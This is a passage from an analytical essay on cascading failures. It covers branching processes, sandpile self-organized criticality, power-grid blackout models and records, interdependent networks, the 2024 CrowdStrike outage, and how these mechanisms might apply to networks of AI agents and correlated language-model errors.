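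In an epidemic with λ = 2, a major outbreak would infect about 80% of people, whereas in a major cascade in CASCADE every part fails. Once a quarter of the population has caught the disease, each new case infects only 1.5 others, because a quarter of the people it reaches are already immune. In CASCADE, the first 250 failures add 0.1 to the load of every survivor, so the 750 survivors have loads between 0.9 and 1, and the next failure causes about three of them to fail. After 500 failures the added load is 0.2, as wide as the original range of loads, so every remaining part fails and no cascade can end with between 500 and 999 failures.

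Dobson and colleagues showed in a 2004 paper that a Poisson branching process closely approximates CASCADE when there are many parts and each failure adds only a little load. In both, λ is the number of parts multiplied by the chance that one failure makes a particular other part fail. With enough parts, λ can exceed one even when that chance is very small. Dobson's team speculated that control systems connecting many components could therefore make a grid more vulnerable, even if each link rarely transmits a failure.

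The branching approximation is good for small and moderate cascades but poor for total collapse. At λ = 1, the chance that all 1,000 parts fail is 0.3% in CASCADE. The branching approximation gives 2.5%, because it counts every cascade that would have passed 1,000 parts in an unlimited system as a total failure.

### Where real systems depart from the model

The branching process assumes that chains of failures don't affect each other. This is reasonable early in a cascade in a large system, when two chains rarely reach the same part. The process matches an epidemic in a population of n only while the number of contacts is small compared with √n. For a population of 1,000, √n is about 32, and Britton advises using the size formula only up to about 20 cases. The branching ratio doesn't apply to common-cause failures, such as that of the fraud detectors that ran on the same model.

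In CASCADE, a part can fail under load from many earlier failures, which weakens the assumption that each failure has a single trigger. But unlike real grids, CASCADE spreads that load equally over every part. *Probabilistic Load-Dependent Cascading Failure with Limited Component Interactions* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) presents a later version in which a failed part adds load to only a random sample of the others. *An Interaction-Dependent Model for Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (Ghasemi, de Meer and Kantz) keeps the total extra load the same but distributes it according to a map of which parts affect which.

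Some parts can trigger more failures than others, so a power law does not always need λ = 1. Large earthquakes, for example, trigger many more aftershocks than small ones. *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (2019) varies the strength of this effect in a branching model. Without the effect, cascade sizes follow the Borel law. As it strengthens, the exponent for smaller cascades rises from 1.5 towards 2, and a second power law replaces the exponential decline among larger ones. This heavy tail appears even at a branching ratio of 0.3, where cascades among identical parts would almost never pass 20 failures. A few very influential parts can produce it, since one of them can trigger hundreds of failures directly.

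The branching ratio can also change during a cascade, most obviously because people react. Rapallo and colleagues simulated COVID-19 in the Italian region of Piedmont, using a detailed model with 4,350 people. In 5,000 runs without restrictions, outbreaks were either small or large, and the large ones typically infected about 56% of the population. In 5,000 runs with the school closures and lockdown of 2020, outbreaks of every size occurred, up to about 41% of the population, and most infected less than 29%. The restrictions interrupted growing outbreaks partway, which filled in much of the gap between small and large ones.

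Finally, λ can differ from one cascade to the next, because a power grid is closer to its limits on a hot afternoon than at night. Suppose λ takes every value between 0 and 1 with equal probability and stays fixed during each cascade. Averaging the Borel formula over those values gives a probability of about 1/(2s²) for a large size s, which is a power law with a tail exponent of 2 and no cutoff. About one cascade in 2,000 would reach 1,000 failures. All of these cascades would be subcritical, so a clean power law is not by itself evidence that a system is at the critical point.

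## Why would a system drift towards the point where all sizes occur?

In a branching process, cascades of every size occur only at the critical point, where each failure triggers exactly one other on average. Power laws turn up in too many places for coincidence to explain why real systems would be at that point. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems move to the critical point by themselves. They called this self-organized criticality and demonstrated it with a sandpile model.

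### A sandpile toppled by hand

The pile is a square grid, and each cell holds a number of grains. (In the original model the numbers stand for the local slope, but the rules are the same.) One grain lands on a random cell. A cell is stable with up to three grains, but at four it topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. A cell at the edge has fewer neighbours, so some of its grains fall off the grid. If a toppling brings a neighbour up to four, that cell topples too. The next grain arrives only when every cell is stable again.

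Below, a grain lands on the centre of a grid three cells wide. Each column shows the whole grid one step later.

| Row | Start | Grain added | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 | 1 4 2 | 2 0 4 | 2 1 0 | 2 1 0 |
| Middle | 2 3 3 | 2 4 3 | 3 0 4 | 3 2 0 | 3 2 2 | 3 3 2 |
| Bottom | 0 2 3 | 0 2 3 | 0 3 3 | 0 3 4 | 0 4 0 | 1 0 1 |

The centre topples first, then the cells above it and to its right, then the two right-hand corners, then the cell below the centre. The avalanche has six topplings, and seven grains leave the grid. A grain on any of the five cells that held fewer than three would have caused no topplings. If the cell to the right of the centre had started with one grain instead of three, the grain in the centre would have caused only two topplings.

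In step 2 two cells topple at once, but the final grid would be the same if they toppled one after the other, in either order. The physicist Deepak Dhar proved that neither the order of topplings in an avalanche nor the order in which grains arrive ever affects the final grid. His paper *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models* explains how this "abelian" property makes parts of the model exactly solvable. For example, the average cell in a large critical pile holds 2.125 grains, well short of the three it can hold without toppling, so not every cell is about to topple.

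### Why nobody has to tune the pile

Early grains on an empty grid mostly stay where they land. As the grid fills, avalanches get longer and more of them reach the edge. The filling stops when, on average, one grain leaves for every grain that arrives. If the pile gets fuller than that, large avalanches carry sand off, and if it gets emptier, avalanches are small and it fills up again.

Grains can leave only over the edge, and they move one cell at a time with no preferred direction. The number of steps they need to get there grows with the square of the grid's width. Each toppling moves four grains, so for one grain to leave per grain added, the average avalanche must have about 360 topplings on a grid 100 cells wide and about 35,000 on a grid 1,000 cells wide. This average grows without limit as the grid gets wider, as it does in a branching process with a ratio of one.

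A small leak inside the pile is enough to create a cutoff. Suppose that, on average, one grain vanished for every 100 moves, or 25 topplings of four grains each. Over time the pile loses as many grains as it gains, so the average avalanche could not exceed 25 topplings on a grid of any size.

Thresholds let cells store sand. Without them, grains would spread out steadily and there would be no avalanches. Slow driving keeps avalanches separate, because grains that arrived during one would blur it into the next. In *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, a review by physicists in the field, Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) propose that thresholds, avalanches and slow driving are together sufficient for self-organized criticality, though they allow that the list may be incomplete. Some physicists have objected that waiting for each avalanche to finish is a kind of tuning, because the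 model needs a "babysitter" to decide when the next grain may fall.

However, balance fixes only the average avalanche size. In the one-dimensional version of the model, the pile builds up to an even slope at the threshold, and each new grain then slides all the way down and off the end. The size of the avalanche depends only on where the grain landed, so all sizes up to the length of the pile are equally likely. Grains in and out still balance, but the avalanche sizes do not follow a power law.

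Physicists have had to measure the exponents in two dimensions by simulation. In *Numerical Determination of the Avalanche Exponents of the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld Model*, Lübeck and Usadel used grids up to 4,096 cells wide and simulated at least half a million avalanches on each. They found a tail exponent of 1.293 for the number of topplings, which means avalanches at least ten times as large are about half as common. In a critical branching process, where chains of failures never run into each other, they are about a third as common. The exponent for the duration of avalanches was 1.480, close to the value of 1.5 for the time a random walk takes to return to its starting point. An avalanche resembles a random walk in this respect because the number of unstable cells goes up and down almost at random, and the avalanche ends when that number reaches zero.

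These figures are less certain than they look. Lübeck and Usadel got 1.247 for the size exponent when they used an older method of extrapolating to an infinite grid on the same simulations. Watkins and colleagues report that physicists never fully settled how avalanche sizes scale in the sandpile, and Watkins and colleagues consider the model a poor example of the theory it launched. Related models, including the Manna model and the Oslo model of a rice pile, show clearer scaling.

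### A power grid that refills its own pile

Carreras, Dobson, Newman and their co-workers built an engineering version of the sandpile, called OPA, in which demand for electricity replaces the grains. The model runs on two timescales. On the fast one, each power line has a small chance of failing every day. The model then calculates how power flows through the remaining lines, and overloaded lines may fail in turn until no more do. *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), which applies OPA to the Balearic Islands, counts a day as a blackout if more than a thousandth of demand goes unmet.

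On the slow timescale, demand grows by about 2% a year, and engineers upgrade the lines involved in the last blackout. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) also includes new generating capacity, which the model adds when the margin over demand falls to a critical value of 20%. Growth uses up slack, and blackouts prompt people to restore it. Economic pressure also uses up slack. Fairley (2013), in *Blackouts Ahead on Our Unruly Power Grids*, recalls the modellers suggesting that pressure to cut costs and raise returns could lead operators to accept ever higher loads.

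This loop holds the grid at a distance from the critical point that depends on how fast demand grows, how much capacity engineers add after a failure, and how often cascades start. Suppose a grid has 1,000 lines, demand grows by 2% a year, and engineers give each line that fails 10% more capacity. To keep up with demand they must upgrade 200 lines a year, so 200 lines must fail. If 20 cascades start each year, they must average ten failures each, which means a branching ratio of 0.9. If 100 start, an average of two failures is enough, and the grid settles at a ratio of 0.5, where large cascades hardly ever happen. If only two start, the ratio climbs to about 0.99. A grid drifts closest to the critical point when small faults are rare, because engineers then get few prompts to upgrade it.

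Planned maintenance weakens the loop. If engineers upgraded 150 of the 200 lines before they failed, the 20 cascades a year would need to average only 2.5 failures each, and the branching ratio would settle at 0.6. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) tested how far several maintenance strategies could suppress large blackouts by moving the system away from criticality, using a simpler model in which the grid gains capacity after every overload failure. People who know about the loop can therefore break it, but they have to pay for capacity before a shortage causes harm.

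Carreras, Dobson and colleagues (2002), in *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*, found that a model grid operating near its two interacting critical points can produce power-law tails similar to those of real blackouts. But reproducing a power law in a model does not establish that the same mechanism causes it in real grids. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) reviews this and other explanations, concludes that the origin of power laws in blackout sizes is still not well understood, and offers a probabilistic explanation in place of self-organization.

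### The same curve from good design

Carlson and Doyle proposed a rival explanation in 1999, called highly optimized tolerance. On their account, power laws arise when people or natural selection shape systems to withstand expected shocks. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with a forest on a grid 32 cells wide. Each cell is empty or holds a tree, and a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after one spark.

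If trees grow at random, the yield peaks near the density at which clusters of trees first connect across the whole forest. Beyond that density, a single spark can burn most of the forest. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle planted trees one at a time on a model grid, each where it raised the expected yield most, with sparks concentrated in one corner. The yield rose above 90%. The trees formed compact blocks separated by empty firebreaks, with small blocks where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare. Fire sizes had a power-law tail, even though the chance of a spark fell off across the grid like the tail of a bell curve.

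Suppose that doubling the length of firebreak in a region halves the size of its fires. If one region is four times as likely to catch fire as another, the forester does best to give it twice as much firebreak, which makes its fires half as large. The largest fires therefore happen in the regions least likely to catch fire, where the forester built the least firebreak. *Re-inventing Willis*, a critique of this and other theories of power laws, points out that the general version of this calculation yields a power law only because it assumes other power laws at the start. The firebreak rule above is one such assumption.

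The two theories predict different responses to change. In a random forest at the critical density, moving a few trees or changing where the sparks land does not alter the distribution of fire sizes. In the designed forest, one tree planted in a firebreak lets a fire through to the next block. If sparks start to land evenly across the designed forest, large fires become more common than small ones, because a large block is more likely to be hit. The designed forest also produces power laws over a range of densities, whereas the random one produces them only near the critical density. Carlson and Doyle therefore suggest looking at how a system responds to small rearrangements, since a radical change in its behaviour probably means that design is responsible.

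The two explanations also differ on where to look for the next disaster. In a sandpile, a huge avalanche starts just like a small one, but in a designed system, a disaster starts with a shock that the designers thought unlikely or a flaw they missed, and the long record of ordinary shocks may contain no example of either.

### How much of the theory survives

The forest-fire model is the best-known case where self-organized criticality did not work as claimed. Trees grow slowly on empty cells, lightning strikes rarely, and each fire clears a connected cluster. This resembles the loop in a power grid, since fuel builds up until a fire removes it. But the model needs lightning to be much rarer than tree growth and fires to be much faster, and Watkins and colleagues note that this amounts to carefully adjusting its parameters. Even then, its fire sizes do not follow a simple scaling law in very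 large simulations.

Experiments with real sand also failed to find robust scaling, though experiments with rice found better evidence of it. Rainfall may be an intermediate case. Rain becomes much heavier above a certain density of water vapour. Evaporation pushes the atmosphere towards that critical value and showers bring it back down, so the atmosphere stays near the value without settling on it. A system may also swing back and forth through its critical point and produce a power law that way, with no self-organization beyond the tendency to stay nearby.

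Power laws have many causes besides self-organized criticality. One of the oldest explanations is that the rich get richer, as when large cities attract more newcomers than small ones. *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of the field, lists this and highly optimized tolerance among the mechanisms. Watkins and colleagues blame much of the controversy on people who treated any power law as evidence for self-organized criticality. The original claim was about correlations across space and time, which event sizes measure only indirectly. They conclude that self-organized criticality is real in some computer models, may occur in earthquakes, solar flares and rain, and is almost certainly not ubiquitous.

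### Does AI deployment have the loop?

AI deployment has many thresholds, such as the limits that triggered the agents in the online shop, but nothing in it obviously corresponds to the grains. Grains don't multiply and can leave the pile only at its edges, whereas one agent can copy an error to ten others, and a check at any point can remove it. If self-organization happens at all, it must involve the checks themselves, with companies removing them while things go well and restoring them after incidents.

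The argument that competition removes safeguards comes from outside AI. In *moloch and the sandpile catastrophe*, a post prompted by the war in Ukraine, Eric Raymond argues that decades of peaceful trade led countries to import food instead of growing their own, until a war could cause mass starvation. "Moloch" is a nickname for competitive pressures that leave everyone worse off. A commenter doubted that the pursuit of efficiency was the only reason large connected systems fail at every scale, and asked for a causal explanation based on how economic organizations work. Raymond replied that investors see reserves as waste and move their money to companies that run without them. His example was carmakers that let their chip contracts lapse in 2020 and could not get the chips back when demand recovered.

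Human checks on AI agents are reserves in this sense. A company that requires a person to approve each payment pays for the approver's time and loses speed, and the approval seems useless as long as the agent makes no serious mistakes. Competitors that drop it can charge less. This mechanism is plausible, but it explains only half of the loop, because pressure in one direction pushes a system through the critical point instead of holding it there. Raymond wrote that complex systems tend towards being "supercritical". Another commenter noted that the European Union pays farmers to produce food that would otherwise be uneconomic, so governments do sometimes buy slack on purpose.

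The other half of the loop would be the response to incidents. In 2026, developers paused some of their work and added controls after serious incidents involving AI agents. Like the upgrades after a blackout, these responses restored some slack, and they count against the idea that competition always wins. But a pause is temporary, unlike an upgraded power line. Other companies were also building agents, and a developer's new controls do nothing for a business that connects agents from several suppliers. If only the worst incidents prompt a response, the many small ones don't restore any slack, unlike in OPA, where even a minor blackout leads to upgrades.

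The strength of the response also affects where a system settles. In the grid with 1,000 lines, doubling the extra capacity per failed line would have lowered the settling point from 0.9 to 0.8. Strict controls after modest incidents could likewise keep AI systems well below the critical point, while weak controls would let them drift towards it. If Carlson and Doyle are right, even strict controls would mostly prevent repeats of known incidents, and the largest losses would come from shocks that nobody had planned for. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so where such a loop would settle is unknown.

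A network of AI agents may never settle at that point. An empty sandpile 100 cells wide needs more than 21,000 grains to reach balance, and until it is nearly full its avalanches are smaller than they will be later. Power grids have had decades to adjust to growth of a few percent a year, but the number of AI agents, their abilities and the connections between them can all change within months. Such rapid change also makes the condition of slow driving harder to meet, because new systems go into use before people have finished dealing with the last incident.

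Rapid growth can carry a system past the critical point before any failure prompts a response. As in CASCADE, the branching ratio rises with the number of parts. If a company doubles its number of connected agents, and each failure is still as likely to bring down any given agent, a ratio of 0.6 becomes 1.2. At 0.6 the average cascade has 2.5 failures, too few to alarm anyone. At 1.2 each initial failure has about a 31% chance of starting a cascade that spreads to a large share of the agents.

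## When does coupling produce a gap instead of a smooth tail?

A network with a branching ratio above one has a gap, because its cascades either die out early or spread to a large part of the system. Other forms of coupling can leave a gap even when most failures trigger no others and no agent intends harm. These forms differ in how much warning people get and in what would close the gap.

The physicist Didier Sornette introduced the term dragon king for an extreme event that is larger or more frequent than the power law for smaller events predicts and that has its own mechanism. In this literature, a black swan is a rare event that lies on the power law. One proposal is that dragon kings occur where parts are alike and strongly coupled, and black swans where parts vary more and are more weakly coupled.

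### Strong nodes that give way

*Self-Organization of Dragon Kings* (Lin, Burghardt and colleagues, 2017) describes two models that differ in a single rule. Both have up to a million nodes, each linked at random to three others, and every node is either weak or strong. At each step the computer picks a random node. If the node is strong, it ages and becomes weak. If it is weak, it fails, and the failure spreads from each failed node to its weak neighbours. All failed nodes then return to service, and each weak node that failed has a small chance of becoming strong. Ageing uses up slack and strengthening after failures restores it, much as in the OPA model of power grids.

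In the "inoculation" model, strong nodes never fail. In the "complex contagion" model, a strong node fails once two of its neighbours have failed.

With a million nodes and an upgrade chance of about one in 3,000, failure sizes in the inoculation model followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.11, up to a cutoff. In the complex contagion model, the smaller failures followed a similar law with an exponent of 1.24, but a separate group of failures each took down more than 99.9% of the nodes.

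The system-wide failures depend on how weak nodes cluster. Strong nodes separate the clusters, and when one weak node fails, its whole cluster fails. A strong node on the border usually has only one link into that cluster, so it survives. If it has two, it fails and can pass the failure on to the next cluster. A cluster ten times as large has about a hundred times as many pairs of outgoing links that could meet at one strong node. Once a second cluster fails, a strong node with one link into each cluster also fails, so each cluster that fails makes further failures more likely.

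Lin and colleagues found that the size of the first cluster at which a system-wide failure has a 50% chance grows roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.59. A network 100 times as large therefore needs a first cluster only about 15 times as large. System-wide failures become rarer in larger networks, but Lin and colleagues' theory suggests that a hundredfold increase in nodes only halves their frequency.

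The size of the first cluster to fail predicted system-wide failures very accurately, and an engineer can measure it in advance by searching a small part of the network. The time since the last such failure did not predict them, and the share of weak nodes in the network was usually a poor predictor. When Lin and colleagues sampled several weak nodes and upgraded one in the largest cluster they found, system-wide failures became rarer by orders of magnitude, with the same average number of upgrades. Sampling only one node at a time made these failures more common than using no such strategy, probably because upgrades otherwise go to nodes that have just failed, and most of those are in large clusters.

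### Many neighbours and rare collapse

Adding connections to a system can make it look safer while making its worst failure larger. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models agents, such as people choosing a product, that switch from off to on once a certain fraction of their neighbours are on. If that fraction is 0.18, an agent with five neighbours switches when one of them does, because one in five is 20%. An agent with six neighbours needs two, because one in six is only 17%. Each extra connection gives a cascade another path but also makes an agent harder to switch.

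The branching ratio combines both effects. For a large random network with a threshold of 0.18, the condition that Watts derived gives these values at the start of a cascade:

| Average number of neighbours | Branching ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6.14 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Watts simulated networks of 1,000 agents at both ends of the range where very large cascades can happen. With 1.05 neighbours on average, cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, as in a critical branching process. With 6.14 neighbours, nearly all cascades were tiny, but one in 1,000 spread through the whole network. The formula assumes an infinite network and gives a ratio slightly below one at that point, but a network of 1,000 agents can still, by chance, have enough connected, easily switched agents for a large cascade.

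The cascade was so large because it also switched agents that a single neighbour cannot switch. Once it had passed through the easily switched agents, the others had two or three neighbours that were on, which was enough to switch them too. As in the CASCADE model, each step makes the next one easier. As the network gains more connections, these global cascades become larger and rarer until they stop altogether.

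Just before that point, a network looks almost exactly like a safe one. The shock that starts the global cascade is no different from hundreds that did nothing, so it gives no warning like the large first cluster in the complex contagion model. The one-in-1,000 estimate is also rough because it rests on a single event. Watts noted that there was too little data to tell in which real systems cascade sizes follow a power law and in which they fall into two separate groups.

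His results also complicate the idea that similar parts produce dragon kings. When agents differed more in their thresholds, global cascades became possible over a wider range of conditions. When they differed more in their number of neighbours, the network withstood random shocks better, although a shock to one of the best-connected agents was more dangerous.

### Networks that depend on each other

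Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this as two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. When some power stations fail, others are cut off from the grid, and the computers that depend on these stations go down. This splits the computer network, and more power stations lose their control.

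Their equations give the share of nodes still working after a random initial loss. In the table, nodes have four links on average within their own network, and the networks are very large.

| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | none |

A single network shrinks gradually and falls apart only after losing 75% of its nodes, while the interdependent pair collapses after losing 38.6%. Just below that point, about 31% of the nodes still work, so a random loss leaves either at least that share working or none. In a finite network, chance decides the outcome close to the threshold. Failures also pass back and forth for the most rounds there, so people have the most time to step in when a system has barely crossed the threshold.

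Well-connected hubs make a single network more robust to random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make interdependent networks less robust. A hub in one network may depend on a node with only one or two links in the other, and the hub fails when that node does.

Connections between networks can also make large cascades rarer. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) ran the sandpile model on two networks of 2,000 nodes. Each node had three links inside its own network and some chance of one link to the other. As that chance rose from almost zero to about 7.5%, cascades that toppled more than half of one network became about 70% rarer. Load that crossed to the neighbouring network usually came to rest there. Beyond about 7.5%, large cascades became more common again, because more of the neighbour's own load spilled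 over.

The best level of connection for one network was not the best for both together. The largest cascades across the whole system grew as the networks gained links between them, mainly because each new link let nodes hold more load. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with external ones rather than adding links, the largest cascades hardly grew. The network with less capacity did best with fewer connections than were best for its neighbour, so two owners would not agree on how many to build. An owner who wanted to avoid small cascades would do best to isolate the network, but this made its large cascades more frequent.

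Adding links between the sandpile networks did not open a gap. In the branching approximation, each toppling still caused one more on average, however many links there were. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues differs because a node in it always fails when the node it depends on fails, whereas a sandpile node can receive a grain without toppling.

### When crossing a threshold gives a heavy tail

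Perrier links the chance of an extreme loss to the chance that some fluctuating quantity, such as the computing power behind an AI system or the strength of an attack on it, crosses a threshold. There is no loss until the quantity crosses the threshold, when the system jumps to a new state and the loss depends on that state.

How the loss grows past the threshold determines whether the losses have a heavy tail and whether the chance of an extreme loss matches the chance of crossing. The proof assumes that the jump becomes infinitely large as the quantity approaches the threshold from above. Suppose the loss is one divided by the distance past the threshold. Small distances are about equally likely, so a distance below 0.001 is a tenth as common as one below 0.01, and a loss above 1,000 is a tenth as common as one above 100. The exceedance curve therefore falls as 1/size, as in the smooth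 insurance record. But such a system would have its largest losses when it barely crosses the threshold, and it is hard to think of a real one. The chance of an extreme loss also keeps falling as the loss grows, so it cannot stay equal to the chance of crossing.

In Perrier's own worked example, by contrast, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so barely crossing it does almost no harm. Extreme losses are then common only if extreme fluctuations are common.

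A threshold produces the clearest gap when crossing it causes a loss of fixed size. If every crossing costs $10 billion, a loss of at least $100 million is exactly as likely as a loss of at least $10 billion. The exceedance curve is flat between those two amounts, and this flat stretch is the gap. A threshold can also produce a smooth tail. Perrier's paper leaves open both what quantity would cross the threshold and how damage grows beyond it.

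### One flaw in many places

Common-cause failures can produce a gap without any failure spreading. An example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers' Windows computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a software version released that February, in which a new type of detection rule had 21 input fields but the code supplied only 20 values. Tests missed the mismatch partly because the test rules accepted anything in the 21st field, as did the first rules sent to customers.

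CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the faulty release to 04:09 UTC on 19 July. One of the new rules checked the 21st field, which made the software try to read a value that did not exist. Because part of the software ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. Each computer had the same flaw and received the same file, so the crashes did not have to spread from one computer to another. Several earlier releases had caused no trouble, so the number of crashes from this flaw went from zero to millions in one step.

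Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But the insurer Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, including every airline among them. It put their losses at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. According to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), CrowdStrike had about 15% of the market for security software in 2023. The number of crashed machines followed from how many ran its software, but the cost also depended on who owned them.

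If one flaw takes down every copy of a product, each incident's size matches the product's market share. Suppose five suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20%, 7% and 3% of a market, and each is equally likely to send out a faulty update. Incidents would come in only five sizes, and two in five would hit at least 30% of customers. With thousands of suppliers of widely varying size, the same process could produce a smooth tail, so the gap comes from market concentration.

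Staged releases also change the sizes of incidents. CrowdStrike didn't stage the release of its faulty update, though it has since adopted staged releases. If it had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

### Do different language models fail together?

Buying from several AI companies protects against a common cause of failure only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) checked this on two public sets of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and one with 349. In the smaller set, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. In the larger set the average was 42%, against about 13%.

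Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

In a simulated job market built on real résumés, twenty firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, that share would have been about 0.3%. Some applicants deserve rejection everywhere, though, so not all of the difference comes from shared error.

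Multiple-choice questions may overstate the problem, because their wrong answers are written to be tempting. The figures also leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters more for a common-cause failure. Even a modest share of common errors is enough to produce a gap. If 1,000 agents each mishandle 1% of unusual requests and their errors are independent, about ten fail on each request, and more than 30 almost never do. If instead a tenth of the errors are shared, all 1,000 agents fail together on one request in 1,000 and about nine fail on each of the others, with almost nothing in between. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

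### Which arrangements of AI agents fit which mechanism

Agents that act on whatever they receive, like the purchasing agent that ordered for 105,000 units, correspond to weak nodes. If nothing else limits them, the branching model applies, and their cascade sizes depend on the branching ratio.

In the complex contagion model, a strong node corresponds to an agent that refuses an unusual payment until two colleagues confirm it. This rule blocks an error by a single agent, but it fails if both colleagues relied on the same bad source. A company could look for shared sources by tracing where confirmations come from, and could put its strictest checks inside the largest group of agents that accept each other's messages without verification. Adding checks at random might use up the budget and leave that group intact.

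Watts's model fits agents that act once a certain share of their peers do, for example by adopting a plan when a fifth of the group supports it. Giving each agent more peers to consult makes one bad plan less likely to spread. It also makes a small test misleading, because a group that collapses entirely once in a thousand trials could easily get through a hundred without harm.

A cloud provider whose agents repair the servers they run on has two interdependent networks. When servers fail, the agents running on them stop, and more servers then go unrepaired. Engineers who can restart servers by hand break this dependence, as long as the company keeps them in practice. Companies that pass surplus work to each other's agents are closer to the linked sandpiles, where a few connections help each company but too many make its largest failures more frequent.

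Businesses that run on the same model face a common-cause failure whose size depends on how many of them use it. A staged release catches a fault that shows up at once, such as a crash, but would miss a flaw that only a rare request triggers, because the new version would pass every stage before that request arrived.

These mechanisms can also combine. Independent faults would hardly ever disable 39% of a large network at once, so a pair of interdependent networks might run for decades without coming near its threshold. The failure of a single model used by 40% of the nodes could cross it. In the example with four links per node, the failure of a model used by 30% of the nodes would leave 56% of the nodes working, and the failure of one used by 40% would leave none.

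## What do blackout records show?

Blackouts are the best-documented test of these models, because US rules have required power companies to report large ones for decades. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the high-voltage grid, published a list of these reports. Companies had to report any uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts (MW) for more than 15 minutes, any loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more, and some other kinds of incident.

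*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) analysed the 427 blackouts on the list from 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. It measured size by customers cut off, megawatts lost and energy unserved (megawatts lost multiplied by restoration time). These measures can rank blackouts differently, because losing 500 MW for ten hours leaves as much energy unserved as losing 5,000 MW for one hour. The tail of the distribution looked like a power law on all three measures. Dobson and colleagues put the tail exponent for North America between 1.3 and 2.0, depending on the measure, and list values from 1.6 to 1.9 for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

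### How steep is the tail?

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) extends the record to 2006, uses the fitting method of Clauset and colleagues, and treats the Eastern and Western grids separately. It also corrects the sizes of four of the largest Western blackouts, because companies had to file their reports soon after the event. Its exponents are for the exceedance curve, so the table adds one to each. The last column gives the test result, and a value of 10% or less rejects the power law.

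| Grid and measure | Tail exponent | Smallest blackout in the fit | Blackouts in the fit | Artificial records that fitted worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, MW | 1.98 | 260 MW | 102 | 68% |
| East, MW | 1.82 | 245 MW | 204 | 4% |
| North America, MW | 2.16 | 850 MW | 123 | 45% |
| West, customers | 1.92 | 82,000 | 70 | 99% |
| East, customers | 1.84 | 110,000 | 153 | 37% |
| North America, customers | 1.82 | 90,000 | 252 | 59% |

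Most of these exponents are close to 2, the value in the smooth insurance record. The power law doesn't fit the megawatts lost in Eastern blackouts, which Carreras and colleagues attribute to a shortage of large blackouts. I doubt that explanation, because the Eastern fit used more blackouts than either of the other two megawatt fits, and a test with more data is better at rejecting a wrong curve.

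Clauset and colleagues had tested a shorter version of the list, which counted the customers cut off in blackouts between 1984 and 2002. Only 59 of the 211 blackouts were above the minimum of 230,000 customers that their method gave, and the exponent was 2.3 ± 0.3. The choice of minimum matters a good deal because it affects the exponent. With an exponent of 2.3, about one in 20 of the blackouts above the minimum is at least ten times that size, and with 1.82 it is about one in seven.

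In "Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data", the power law passed a goodness-of-fit test on blackout sizes, but several other curves would pass too. A lognormal and a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an exponential and faster than a power law, both fitted very slightly better, though chance could easily explain the differences. The power law fitted better than a plain exponential, but not by enough to rule out the exponential, as was the case for only three of the paper's 24 data sets. The paper calls the support for a power law in blackouts "moderate". The record is good evidence that large blackouts are much more common than they would be if failures were independent, but it is only weak evidence for any particular formula.

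The blackout record has no gap within the sizes it covers. The largest Western blackout in it, in August 1996, cut off about 30,000 MW, a fifth of what a collapse of the whole Western grid would cut off. Neither the Eastern nor the Western grid has collapsed completely, so the record has no data on blackouts that large. Carreras and colleagues point out that, in their models, total collapses could be exponentially rare or, if failures spread more readily, more common than the power law predicts.

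### Frequency times cost

The risk from blackouts of a given size is how often they happen multiplied by what each one costs. Carreras and colleagues estimated how many blackouts the Western grid would have in 200 years if the recorded pattern held. They assumed that larger blackouts last longer, so cost grows as size to the power 1.5. The table applies this rule to two size ranges and treats each blackout as the smallest size in its range.

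| Power lost | Number in 200 years | Cost of one | Frequency × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 MW | 441 | 1 | 441 |
| At least 10,000 MW | 18 | 89 | about 1,600 |

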